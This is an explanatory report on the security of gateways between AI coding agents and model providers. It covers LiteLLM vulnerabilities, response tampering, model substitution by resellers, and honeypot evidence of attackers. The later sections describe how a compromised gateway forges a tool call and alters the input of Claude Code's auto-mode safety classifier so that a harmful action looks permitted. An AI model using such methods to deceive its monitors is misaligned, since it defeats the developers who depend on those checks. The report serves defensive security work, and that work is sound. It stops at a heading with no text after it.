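# The security of gateways between AI agents and language models

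## How an agent reaches a model through a gateway

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls that come back, and reports the results in its next request. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way inside a developer's project, where their tools edit files, run shell commands and install software packages. The model runs on the machines of a provider, which may be the company that trained it or a firm that hosts it. Many agents send their requests to a gateway, a service that forwards them to one or more providers and passes the replies back. Engineers also call this service a proxy, router or relay.

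Companies install gateways largely for administrative reasons, such as holding keys and controlling spending. But a gateway handles every prompt and reply in readable form, which makes it useful for monitoring agents and valuable to attackers. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, reported that attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, on 24 March 2026. In April, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) described nine third-party gateways, eight free and one paid, that inserted malicious code into models' replies.

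### One request, out and back

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, two settings on the developer's machine direct the request to the gateway: the gateway's address and a credential for it. The developer can enter them by hand, or the employer can push them to every machine through centrally managed settings. According to Anthropic, a developer's own shell setting does not override a centrally managed address.

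Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* distinguishes between developer and provider credentials. The gateway issues a developer credential to each person, but this credential does not give access to the model provider directly. For that, the gateway holds a provider credential for the organisation's account, which is billed for model use, and attaches it to all the traffic it forwards. In LiteLLM, the developer credential is a virtual key. The provider credential, or provider key, normally travels only between the gateway and the provider, so developers can use a model without holding the provider key themselves.

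The request carries the agent's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, and any project files the agent has read. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes how the gateway handles it. The gateway first checks that the virtual key exists and is within its budget, looking in a fast cache, then in its database if the key is not there. It applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. Then it picks a deployment, which is an account or endpoint where the model is available. Deployments that share a model name form a group, and the gateway spreads requests across the group. If a call fails, the gateway retries on another deployment in the same group. If the group fails, it tries the next group on a fallback list, and that group may serve a different model. Finally, it translates the request into the provider's format and sends it on with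 the provider key.

The gateway's database holds both virtual keys and provider keys. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes each virtual key as a record of its permitted models, budget and spending so far; an administrator creates these records with a master key and can block any of them. A leaked virtual key therefore exposes a limited allowance. Provider keys are far more valuable to an attacker, and Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) points out that one gateway can hold keys for more than 100 providers. According to LiteLLM's *Production rollout*, LiteLLM encrypts stored provider credentials with another secret, the salt key. This helps if someone steals a copy of the database, but much less if someone controls the running gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt the provider keys to use them.

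The reply streams back while the model is still producing it. According to Anthropic's protocol guide, Claude Code reads each event as it arrives and stalls if the gateway holds the response until it is complete. A tool call also arrives in pieces. The documentation for LangWatch, another gateway, describes an opening event that announces the call, text fragments that join to form its arguments, and a closing event. The agent's software then executes this structured instruction on the developer's machine, for example to run the project's tests. The output goes into the next request, so the gateway also receives the test log, the contents of any file the agent opened, and any password a command printed. LiteLLM records the spending and writes its logs in the background after the reply has been sent.

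A gateway carries only the traffic between agent and model. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly for version checks and downloads, and its safety check on web addresses also bypasses the gateway. Commands that the agent runs can open their own network connections. The gateway therefore records the instruction to act and the agent's report of the result, but not the action itself.

### Two encrypted connections with a readable middle

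Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts a connection between two endpoints and lets the client check that it has reached the endpoint it asked for. A request through a gateway uses two such connections. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request, a step called TLS termination, and opens a new connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that, by design, the whole interaction exists as plaintext inside the gateway for the duration of each request.

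The connections from the agent to the gateway and from the gateway to the provider can both be secure. Both certificates are genuine, because the agent has reached the gateway named in its settings and the gateway has reached the provider. But each connection protects data only between its two ends. An eavesdropper on a café's wireless network or inside an internet carrier sees ciphertext, and must break the encryption or get the client to accept a false certificate to read or alter the data. A gateway operator needs to do neither, because the user has configured the agent to give the gateway the plaintext.

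Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, call this authorised plaintext access and also contrast it with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Prompt injection succeeds only if the model follows those instructions. A malicious gateway can instead change the provider's harmless reply on its way back to the agent, without influencing the model. This is called response tampering.

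In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, so nothing in a reply would show the agent that a gateway had changed it. Anthropic's interface runs one related check on requests that include the model's earlier reasoning. It rejects such a request if the surrounding conversation differs from the one that produced the reasoning, so a gateway that rewrites conversations can trigger a rejection. But this check runs at the provider and gives the agent no evidence about the reply it is about to act on.

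### Why people use gateways, and who runs them

Companies have good reasons to use a gateway. It gives developers one interface to several models, and the company can change provider without touching their machines. The company can also set a budget for each team, keep provider keys off laptops, and record every request in one place. LiteLLM also offers content rules, such as masking personal data before a prompt reaches the model. In *Splunking the LLM Gateways*, Soto recommends that security teams use the logs to monitor what agents do. A gateway must be able to read prompts to mask or log their contents, so customers who want these features need it to terminate TLS.

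How much that matters depends on who operates the gateway. With self-hosted software, such as LiteLLM or the gateway that Anthropic ships inside Claude Code, the operator is the user's own organisation, which is already entitled to see most of this material. The main dangers are then software flaws, stolen keys and malicious updates.

Hosted aggregators are businesses that run the gateway for their customers. The best known is OpenRouter, founded in 2023, which offers hundreds of models through one account and charges a small fee on usage. The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy it, reportedly for $7.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The rise of the AI marketplace*. Customers can hold the aggregator to its terms, but their prompts also reach the company hosting the model, and several companies may host the same one. 一色 (Isshiki)'s September 2026 article in Japanese,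 *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*, explains that OpenRouter by default picks the host by price and availability, so prompts to the same model can go to a different company each time unless the user fixes the choice.

Resellers are the least accountable. Liu and colleagues bought access from 28 of them through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers* that people use resellers because they are cheaper, take convenient forms of payment, or offer models unavailable in the user's region. The user may know nothing about the operator beyond a web address, and some operators tamper with replies. A request can also pass through several gateways in turn, and the user then cannot tell from a faulty reply which one caused the fault.

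### Confidentiality, integrity and knowing who answered

A user may want three different things from this channel, and getting one does not bring the others.

Confidentiality means that only parties the user has accepted read the exchange. It is the hardest of the three to test from outside. Wu and colleagues observe that a gateway can store every conversation while returning correct answers, so testing the answers cannot show whether the exchange is confidential.

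Integrity means that requests and replies arrive unchanged. Xie and colleagues define it by two equalities: if the client submits a request *b* and the provider receives *b′*, then *b′* = *b*; if the provider returns a reply *r* and the client accepts *r′*, then *r′* = *r*. Many honest gateways deliberately fail this standard. LiteLLM translates between providers' formats, and it downloads and re-encodes an image when a provider does not accept links. Masking personal data also breaks the first equality. For such gateways, the practical question is whether the user agreed to the change, which cannot be determined from the bytes alone. For an agent, an unwanted change does the most damage in a tool call. Fu and colleagues split a reply into the text that a developer reads and the part that the software executes. The executable part can change while the explanation beside it still looks sensible.

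A gateway can also silently send a request to a different model from the one the agent named. LiteLLM lets an administrator set this up by defining an alias, and the example in its documentation sends requests for an OpenAI model to a group of small open-weight models labelled as a free tier. A company may do this to control its own costs, but a reseller who does it while charging for the advertised model is committing fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial model services, found that one service's "GPT-5" gave answers matching the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

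Wu and colleagues looked for such differences at 20 resellers and other third-party gateways offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper substitutes tend to miss, then compared the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price differed from the official service on at least one of the two models, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With groups this small, the gap could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairings of gateway and model, seven changed from suspicious to clear or the reverse. A difference also doesn't prove that another model answered, since hidden instructions, altered settings or stored answers could produce one too. *KBF* (2026), which introduced the kind of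 question that Wu and colleagues built on, reports clearer results, with all 155 tested substitutions detected and no false alarms in 16 controls. An auditor can evidently detect a wholesale swap, but a user of an ordinary gateway still has to trust the operator about which model produced any single reply.

### Auto-approval

An agent may need a person's approval before it acts on a tool call. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto-approval removes this step. In bypass mode Claude Code acts without asking, while in auto mode a second model, a classifier, reviews each action in the person's place and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous.

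Auto-approval has become normal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode became the default that month for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and since 28 September it has been the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan unless someone changes it, according to the changelog reproduced in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026). Liu and colleagues saw more extreme use among people whose traffic reached their decoy gateways, with 401 sessions already running in a fully autonomous mode. Those users had ended up on an unknown and badly secured service, so they are unlikely to be typical.

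An altered tool call is more dangerous when a coding agent runs commands with the developer's own permissions. A person who approves each step may notice the change, but with auto-approval the agent can run the altered command within moments of receiving it.

It is less obvious how much protection is lost, because the people reading the prompts were never very attentive. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, much as a tampering gateway would. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the testers were not working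 on their own code, which they might have treated more carefully. Anthropic's protocol guide also indicates that when an agent uses a gateway, the classifier's requests pass through it too, so this check depends on the same channel as the reply it is checking.

### How widely people use gateways

Published download figures for LiteLLM differ by a factor of about a thousand. Infosecurity Magazine gave it "almost 100,000 downloads a month" in October 2026, while the *litellm* page on the download counter pepy.tech showed 96,969,554 downloads over 30 days in mid-November, and 3.53 billion in all. The magazine's figure is too low, apparently because it printed thousands instead of millions. The pepy.tech figure doesn't measure how many gateways are running, because it includes downloads by automated build systems, which may fetch the same package many times a day, and because a single application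 can use LiteLLM as a programming library without running a gateway. The older version 1.82.6, which predates the malicious releases of March, still accounted for 7.4 million downloads in the latest quarter.

Sources differ on how many stars LiteLLM has on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users give stars to projects they like. Fu and colleagues put the count at roughly 40,000 in July 2026, while Star History's *BerriAI/litellm* showed 63,200 on 12 November. The July figure was probably already out of date when it appeared, because at the recent rate of about 440 new stars a week the project would have gained only about 8,000 in between.

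Wiz's measure is more useful for judging exposure because it counts the environments where the software is present. Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data in March 2026, and in roughly a third in September.

OpenRouter reports its traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Walker, the company's head of insights, writes in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that traffic grew from about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 164 trillion by late September 2026. According to Walker, software agents overtook people as the main source of these tokens on 6 February 2026. Pulse 2.0's *OpenRouter* reported that the company claimed more than 8 million users in May 2026.

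## The SQL injection in LiteLLM's key check, April 2026

In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, that let anyone who could reach a gateway over the network query its database without logging in. That database holds the gateway's virtual keys and provider keys.

### How SQL injection works

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. When someone types Austen, the program builds this query:

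`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If the program simply pastes in whatever the visitor types, a search for O'Brien causes trouble:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads the author's name as O and the rest as part of the command, then returns an error. An attacker who types valid SQL after the apostrophe gets no error, and the database runs that SQL with the program's permissions. In the library's case, the attacker might get the members' home addresses instead of a list of books.

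A parameterised query keeps the command and the visitor's text apart. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it and sends the text separately:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = $1`

The database works out the structure of the command without the text, so it can only use the text as a value to compare with the author column. A search for O'Brien now finds O'Brien's books, and a search for a piece of SQL finds nothing because no author has that name.

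### What went wrong in LiteLLM

LiteLLM looks up each caller's key to decide whether to serve the request. According to the official advisory, reproduced in the open-source vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), LiteLLM inserted the key into the text of the database query. An attacker needed no account because this happened while the gateway was still checking the key. The flaw affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixes it. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

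The advisory credits Tencent YunDing Security Lab with the discovery. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, write that the report came through the company's bug bounty programme and that they released the fix before publishing the advisory.

The security testing firm Bishop Fox reproduced the flaw in a laboratory and traced its cause. Bishop Fox's *CVE-2026-42208* explains that LiteLLM already parameterised almost all its other database queries and normally protected this one by hashing the key first. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from the key and made only of digits and a few letters, so it cannot contain SQL. But LiteLLM hashed only keys that began with its standard prefix, and a separate check rejected all the others.

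An attacker could exploit the flaw by sending a key that LiteLLM would reject. When the check failed, LiteLLM's error handler passed the raw key to the same database lookup to find details about it for its records. The variable that carried the key had a name suggesting a hash, so a reviewer could easily have missed the problem. The unsafe query was already in version 1.81.15, but version 1.81.16 added the route through the error handler.

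In version 1.83.7, the developers fixed the query itself by replacing the pasted-in key with a placeholder, so the fix holds whichever part of the program calls the lookup. For operators who could not upgrade at once, the advisory suggested turning off error logs, which closes the route through the error handler. Bishop Fox concluded from reading the source code that turning off the logs would not protect installations that run Python with assertion checks disabled, because there the gateway skips the rejection and passes the raw key straight to the lookup. The firm did not test this second route.

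Developers and build systems were still downloading LiteLLM version 1.82.6, which OSV lists as vulnerable, in large numbers in autumn 2026. The flaw does not affect those who use LiteLLM only as a programming library.

### What the database held

In *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the cloud security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) identifies three tables as the most valuable. One holds the virtual keys, another the stored provider credentials, and the third the gateway's environment settings, which typically include the master key and the database connection details.

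SQL injection in an ordinary web application mainly exposes that application's own records. LiteLLM is built to hold credentials for other companies' services, so the damage can spread to all of them. Clark says a single database row might hold an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrative rights and a credential for Amazon's model service. He considers the theft of such a database closer to the compromise of a cloud account than to a typical web application breach.

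A thief may not be able to use the stolen keys and credentials straight away. Clark warns that an attacker could replay a stolen virtual key from any address, but Bishop Fox points out that LiteLLM stores virtual keys only as hashes, and recovering a key from its hash takes a great deal of computation. The thief would need the salt key to use the stored provider credentials.

The practical impact depends on the deployment, including its database permissions, as Dholakia and Jaffer say. In the standard Docker installation that Bishop Fox tested, LiteLLM connected to its database with full administrative rights, so injected SQL could change the tables as well as read them, including the permissions and budgets attached to each virtual key. Even without a usable key, an attacker could learn who in the company uses which models and on what budget, which would help in writing convincing fraudulent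 messages to those people.

### The first recorded attempts

LiteLLM published the fixed version on 18 April and the advisory in its own code repository on 20 April. The advisory reached GitHub's global database, which feeds the automatic alerts that many companies rely on, at 16:17 UTC on Friday 24 April. Clark and his colleagues recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes later, at 04:24 on Sunday 26 April.

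News coverage repeated the 36-hour figure, which counts from the second publication. The attempt came more than five days after the first publication and about eight days after the fix became available. An operator who followed LiteLLM's releases therefore had over a week to upgrade, while one who waited for an automatic alert had about 36 hours, over a weekend. The CVE record did not appear until 8 May, too late for anyone relying on the CVE system.

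The sender made 17 attempts in 21 minutes, all aimed at the three tables. After another 21 minutes, a second address on the same network sent a revised set within 25 seconds, then tried LiteLLM's key-management functions without a credential. Clark thinks one person or group was behind both, using an automated tool. The requests targeted the secrets rather than the tables of users and teams, and some used the exact capitalisation of LiteLLM's table names, which a general-purpose scanner would not include. Clark infers that the sender had read LiteLLM's public database design or had help from a language model. The advisory and the open-source code contained enough information to build the attack without a published example.

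Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key, create a new virtual key or call a provider with stolen credentials. Clark calls the finding "not a confirmed compromise" and leaves open whether the sender failed to extract a usable key or extracted one and chose not to use it.

Bishop Fox's laboratory results make failure by far the more likely explanation, although neither company says so. The attempts that Sysdig recorded all used LiteLLM's standard key prefix, so a vulnerable gateway would have hashed them before the lookup, and the injected SQL would never have reached the database. The attempts also relied on the gateway returning the stolen data in its reply, but in Bishop Fox's tests the gateway always sent the same refusal, and information leaked only through the response time. If Bishop Fox is right about the code, the recorded attempts could not have worked, and the sender had studied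 the database's layout but not the key check that runs before the lookup.

Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Clark had reported attempts to reach database tables, and no extraction, but SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reported that attackers had exploited the flaw "to access database tables" and had not abused the extracted keys.

### The official listing, and a confirmed theft

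The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CISA added this one on 8 May 2026 and rated its exploitation as "active", according to the agency's entry in the CVE record. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* lists 11 May, three days later, as the deadline for federal agencies to act.

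CISA may have based the listing on attacks other than those Sysdig recorded, but it did not describe any, as Security.NL's *VS waarschuwt voor actief misbruik van SQL Injection-lek in LiteLLM* noted at the time. The listing does not identify a victim or mention anyone obtaining a key.

The lack of known victims is weak reassurance, because an attack through this flaw looks much like an ordinary failed login in the gateway's logs. Dholakia and Jaffer advised operators whose gateways had been reachable from an untrusted network to search the database's query history for signs of an attack. Clark recommended assuming that any vulnerable gateway on the public internet had been compromised and replacing every key it held. Clark's advice takes more work, but it does not require a complete query history.

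A confirmed theft from a LiteLLM database came to light in August. Microsoft (2026) investigated the attack, which probably used a different flaw, a command injection vulnerability that let the attackers run their own programs on the gateway. They searched its environment settings for provider keys, the master key and the database connection details. Then they connected to the database, copied the tables of models and virtual keys, and sent the contents out in small pieces. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and installed a way to return later.

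This attack reached the table of virtual keys that the sender in April had tried to read. It was also more dangerous than reading the database alone, because the attackers controlled the running gateway, where encryption does little to protect the provider keys.

### How attackers search for gateways

Security companies study such attackers with honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors try to do. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions.

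Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Requests from the two addresses tested more than 73 model endpoints for misconfigured gateways that might give free access to commercial models. Most were harmless questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, probably meant to reveal which model answered without setting off an alarm. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had long been used to exploit other vulnerabilities. It thinks security researchers probably ran a second campaign, which tried to make servers contact outside addresses.

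Access to someone else's gateway can be resold. Techzine describes an operation that the security company Pillar Security tracked through 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Its participants searched for exposed AI services, checked that the access worked and made money from it. In this form of theft, which security researchers call LLMjacking, the victim pays for the model use.

Honeypots that imitate LiteLLM give more direct evidence. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who used tools written specifically for this gateway. Some exploited a flaw that made the part of LiteLLM that connects agents to outside tools accept any key. Others ran code on the decoy and read the master key from the program's memory, since it was not stored on disk. They also checked which model the gateway was serving. Wiz explains that this helps an attacker decide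 whether to steal the provider key, use the model at the victim's expense or move on.

Honeypots can show that attackers are looking for gateways, but not how many real ones they could enter. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in February 2026, and according to Expert Insights, 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no authentication at all, and the other 103 required a key but accepted the published one.

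An attacker who finds such a gateway doesn't need SQL injection, because the master key is enough to issue new virtual keys and use every model the gateway can reach. The security company Zenity also ran decoys. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that visitors to LiteLLM's administrative functions overwhelmingly sent either no key or a default one. LiteLLM checks keys only if the operator has set a master key, so both approaches work on a carelessly installed gateway.

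Upgrading to version 1.83.7 fixes the database query but does not replace a default master key. Expert Insights reported in September that two common ways of installing LiteLLM still used the default key, so operators who used either had to change the key themselves.

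## From an ordinary account to forged model replies

Until spring 2026, anyone with an ordinary account on a LiteLLM gateway could become its administrator, run programs on its server and change the replies that agents received from their models. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, published in June, describes the three flaws that made this possible and demonstrates the attack on Claude Code.

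Exploiting these flaws required a valid virtual key, unlike the SQL injection in LiteLLM's key check, which needed no account. That is still a low barrier in a company that issues a key to every developer. A stolen virtual key should expose only a limited allowance, but on the affected versions it could give an attacker access to every provider key and every conversation on the gateway.

### A limit that also granted access

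LiteLLM gives each user a role. Internal users, the default, can call models and create virtual keys for themselves, while a proxy administrator can change anything on the gateway. Each management function has its own web address, called a route. LiteLLM uses a route check to decide whether the caller may reach the function, and a further check inside the function to decide what they may do there, such as whose record they may change.

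A virtual key can also have a list of the routes it may use. The list is meant to restrict the key, so that a company can issue one that only calls models. LiteLLM enforced this restriction, but when a user's role did not permit a request, the route check still allowed it if the route was on the list. The list could therefore give a key access that its owner did not have.

That would have done little harm if only administrators could write the list, but a flaw, CVE-2026-47101, let ordinary users write it too. When an internal user created a key, LiteLLM confirmed that the key would belong to that user and then stored the list exactly as submitted, so the user could put every route on it. Several other functions that create or change keys had the same flaw, and the developers needed three separate code changes to fix it.

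### Editing one's own role

Even if a key passes the route check everywhere, the function that handles a request can still reject it, so the key does not by itself make its owner an administrator. But some of the most sensitive functions accepted requests they should have rejected. The LiteLLM function that lets users update their own record checked that the record belonged to the caller, but not which fields the caller was changing. A user who reached this function could therefore change their role to proxy administrator (CVE-2026-47102).

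Internal users needed the unrestricted key to get that far. Organisation administrators, who should control only their own part of the gateway, could reach the function by design and needed no other flaw. STAR Labs, another security company, found the same weakness while preparing for a hacking contest. It points out in *Race Against The Patch* that LiteLLM already stopped ordinary users from creating new administrators, but the developers had not applied the same rule to updates of existing accounts.

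### Code in a content filter

LiteLLM calls its content rules guardrails, and administrators can write one kind as a Python program. LiteLLM ran these programs on the gateway in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate code from the rest of the machine. The sandbox provided a short list of approved functions, but Python also adds all its built-in functions unless the developer removes them, and LiteLLM's developers had not. A submitted rule could therefore open files and start other programs (CVE-2026-40217).

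X41 D-Sec, also a security company, independently found a way to run code through the function for testing such rules. That function did search submitted programs for forbidden words, but X41 got past the search, as did STAR Labs by a different method. STAR Labs argues that the design was unsound because the sandbox contained ordinary Python functions that a program could use to reach the rest of LiteLLM. In April the developers replaced the word list with RestrictedPython, a library that limits what Python code can do.

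Only administrators should have been able to submit these rules, but the unrestricted key let internal users do it too. On some gateways, an attacker needed no key. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* notes that LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator if the operator had not set a master key.

### Relying on an earlier check

In all three cases, the developers had written one part of LiteLLM as if another part had, in Obsidian's words, "already checked" the request. The route check used the key's list even though LiteLLM had never verified it. The functions for guardrails and user records relied on the route check to keep ordinary users out, and a weak sandbox seemed tolerable if only administrators could use it.

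On 24 February the developers made the guardrail functions themselves require the administrator role. Because of this second check, from version 1.82.0 an internal user with an unrestricted key could no longer submit code directly, even though the flaw in key creation stayed open for another two months. The same user could still change their role to administrator first and then submit the code.

Administrators can run programs on the server without exploiting a flaw. LiteLLM can connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and an administrator can have it start a tool as a program on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM accepts only programs on an approved list, but the list includes Python and other interpreters, which run any code they are given. STAR Labs quotes a comment in LiteLLM's source code that calls this an "accepted residual risk" because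 only administrators can use the feature.

Obsidian's researchers could still take control of a server in this way on version 1.88.0, which contains the fixes for all three flaws. They regard this as a design trade-off and recommend treating the administrator role as access to the server itself. If they are right, any future flaw that lets a user become an administrator will also let that user run code.

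### Forging a tool call

An intruder on the server can obtain the gateway's secrets and read the conversations passing through it, but Obsidian focused more on what an intruder could change.

Its researchers connected Claude Code to Anthropic's models through a LiteLLM gateway, ran it in auto mode and used the three flaws to take over the gateway. In the demonstration, the developer types only "hello". The gateway forwards it to the provider, then replaces the model's reply with a forged tool call. Claude Code executes the call, which gives the researchers control of the developer's machine.

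Auto mode's classifier should have been an obstacle, but its request also passed through the gateway, which altered the context so that the action appeared permitted. Anthropic's test results for the classifier are weak evidence of how it performs when an attacker can rewrite its input.

Prompt injection has to persuade the model, so training the model to refuse can reduce the danger. In Obsidian's demonstration, the model received only a greeting, and its reply never reached the agent. Better training would not have helped, because the model did not produce the harmful instruction. A filter that searches web pages and files for hidden instructions would have found nothing either. Protection has to come from something the gateway cannot alter, such as limits on what the agent's commands can do on the developer's machine.

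The researchers intercepted the traffic using callbacks, a built-in feature of LiteLLM. A callback is code that LiteLLM runs at set points while it handles a request. Companies normally use callbacks for tasks such as sending records to a logging service, so callbacks receive prompts and replies in readable form. LiteLLM also lets callbacks change the text. An intruder who installs one can therefore read and rewrite the traffic of every agent that uses the gateway.

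The gateway loads callbacks from its configuration file and does not show them in its administrative web pages, so an administrator who checks only those pages will miss a malicious one. Obsidian recommends inspecting the file and checking that nobody has altered LiteLLM's own code. The second check is necessary because an intruder who can run programs on the server could change that code without using a callback.

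This was a demonstration, and in June The Hacker News noted that Obsidian had not reported anyone using the chain in a real attack. The chain also required a gateway with unpatched flaws, but an intruder who gained control of the server by other means could forge replies in the same way.

### Four months from report to publication

Obsidian reported the flaws to LiteLLM by email on 19 February 2026 and also submitted them to the bug bounty site Huntr. The developers made the first guardrail repair five days later, but Obsidian heard nothing from them. On 26 February it opened a public issue on GitHub to ask whether the email had arrived. It asked again on 1 April, having heard nothing for almost six weeks.

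The other fixes came that month. On 9 April the developers stopped ordinary users from setting the route list when creating or changing a key. They restricted the role field on 10 April, replaced the guardrail sandbox on 15 April and closed the remaining ways to set the route list on 24 April. Although the developers were slow to reply, they had limited the most direct way to run code within a week. They took 50 days to fix the role flaw.

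Obsidian confirmed the fixes on 6 May and asked for CVE numbers for the two flaws that still lacked them. After two more weeks without an answer, it turned to VulnCheck, a company that can assign such numbers. Until then, a security team that relied on CVE alerts would not have heard about either flaw. Obsidian published its research on 11 June.

Sources disagree about when all the fixes became available. Obsidian dates version 1.83.14-stable, the first to contain them all, to 25 April. STAR Labs dates it to 2 May, and The Hacker News reports that GitHub lists the same date. Obsidian and STAR Labs also disagree about 1.83.10-stable, which Obsidian dates to 22 April and STAR Labs to 28 April. The similar gaps suggest that they are dating different steps in the release process. Even if the later date for 1.83.14-stable is right, operators had 40 days to upgrade before Obsidian published the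 details.

### A single step to running code

Another flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let an ordinary user run programs on the gateway without first becoming an administrator. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP tool before saving it, and the test starts whatever program the user has specified. Saving a tool required the administrator role, but testing one required only a valid virtual key. Version 1.83.7 restricted testing to administrators too.

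Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that a flaw in Starlette, the framework LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, let callers skip the gateway's key check. Combined with a flaw in LiteLLM itself, this let anyone who could reach a gateway with old versions of both packages run programs on it. Horizon3.ai gave the pair of flaws the maximum severity score of 10.

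CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June. Federal agencies had until 22 June to deal with it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). CISA again gave no account of the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that it was not publicly known who was behind them, whether they had succeeded, or whether the attackers had also used the Starlette flaw.

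The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) includes data from the Shadowserver Foundation, whose honeypots recorded attempts to exploit the flaw from July onwards, with 167 connections on 7 November, more than six months after the fix. Attempts on these decoys do not show how many real gateways were compromised, but the theft that Microsoft investigated in August also probably began with a command injection in LiteLLM.

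### The race before Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for using previously unknown flaws to break into products. The Berlin edition in May 2026 included LiteLLM as a target, and the organisers agreed that entrants could start with an internal user's virtual key. STAR Labs prepared four chains of flaws, each of which gave control of the server.

| LiteLLM version | Starting point | What the chain combined | What ended it |
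|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3 | No key, but an optional setting had to be on | An overloaded database made the gateway treat the caller as an administrator, who could then run code | Patches, and the organisers' refusal to allow the setting |
| 1.83.7 | Internal user's key | Unchecked route permissions, then the self-assigned administrator role | A check on the role field |
| 1.83.10 | Internal user's key | Unchecked route permissions, then an invitation feature that disclosed an administrator's key | A new check on invitations |
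| 1.83.14 | Internal user's key | A stored setting that made the gateway send out its master key | A check when the gateway stores the setting |

The fix for the role flaw that Obsidian had reported in February apparently broke the 1.83.7 chain. According to STAR Labs' dates, new stable versions then came out every four to nine days until early May. The company thinks they came so quickly because of a rebuilt release system, reports from other researchers and probably an effort to strengthen LiteLLM before the contest.

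STAR Labs found some of the flaws by studying recent repairs. The developers had begun checking the route list on new keys, for example, but LiteLLM still accepted similar permissions in another part of the same request. An incomplete repair also left the master-key leak open. Administrators can refer to a secret by name in LiteLLM's settings, and the gateway looks up the value when it needs it. On 13 April the developers stopped users from naming secrets in ordinary model requests, but a user could still store such a reference with a virtual key. The gateway would later look up the master key and send it to a server of the user's choice.

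STAR Labs never competed with its LiteLLM entry because the contest had too many registrations. It later found that the organisers had used a build of 1.83.14 without the fix for the master-key leak. Its exploit still obtained the key on that build and, with a small change, again took control of the server. Obsidian's advice to install 1.83.14-stable or later is correct for the three flaws it reported, but an ordinary user could still take over a server running that version by another route.

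Two other entrants did break into LiteLLM on stage. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) records that a contestant called k3vg3n combined three flaws and won $40,000 on 14 May. A team from Ikotas Labs used flaws that were already known and received $8,000. Obsidian, X41 and STAR Labs were all working on the same software that spring, so an attacker with similar skills could probably have found a chain of flaws too. STAR Labs used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code. The model found individual flaws, including one within minutes, and the researchers worked out how to combine them.

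Real attackers have tried to steal the master key in a similar way. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes how attackers asked LiteLLM to test its connection to a model at an address they controlled, using the master key as the credential. Each source address was active for one day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests the campaign was automated.

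### Check Point's two flaws

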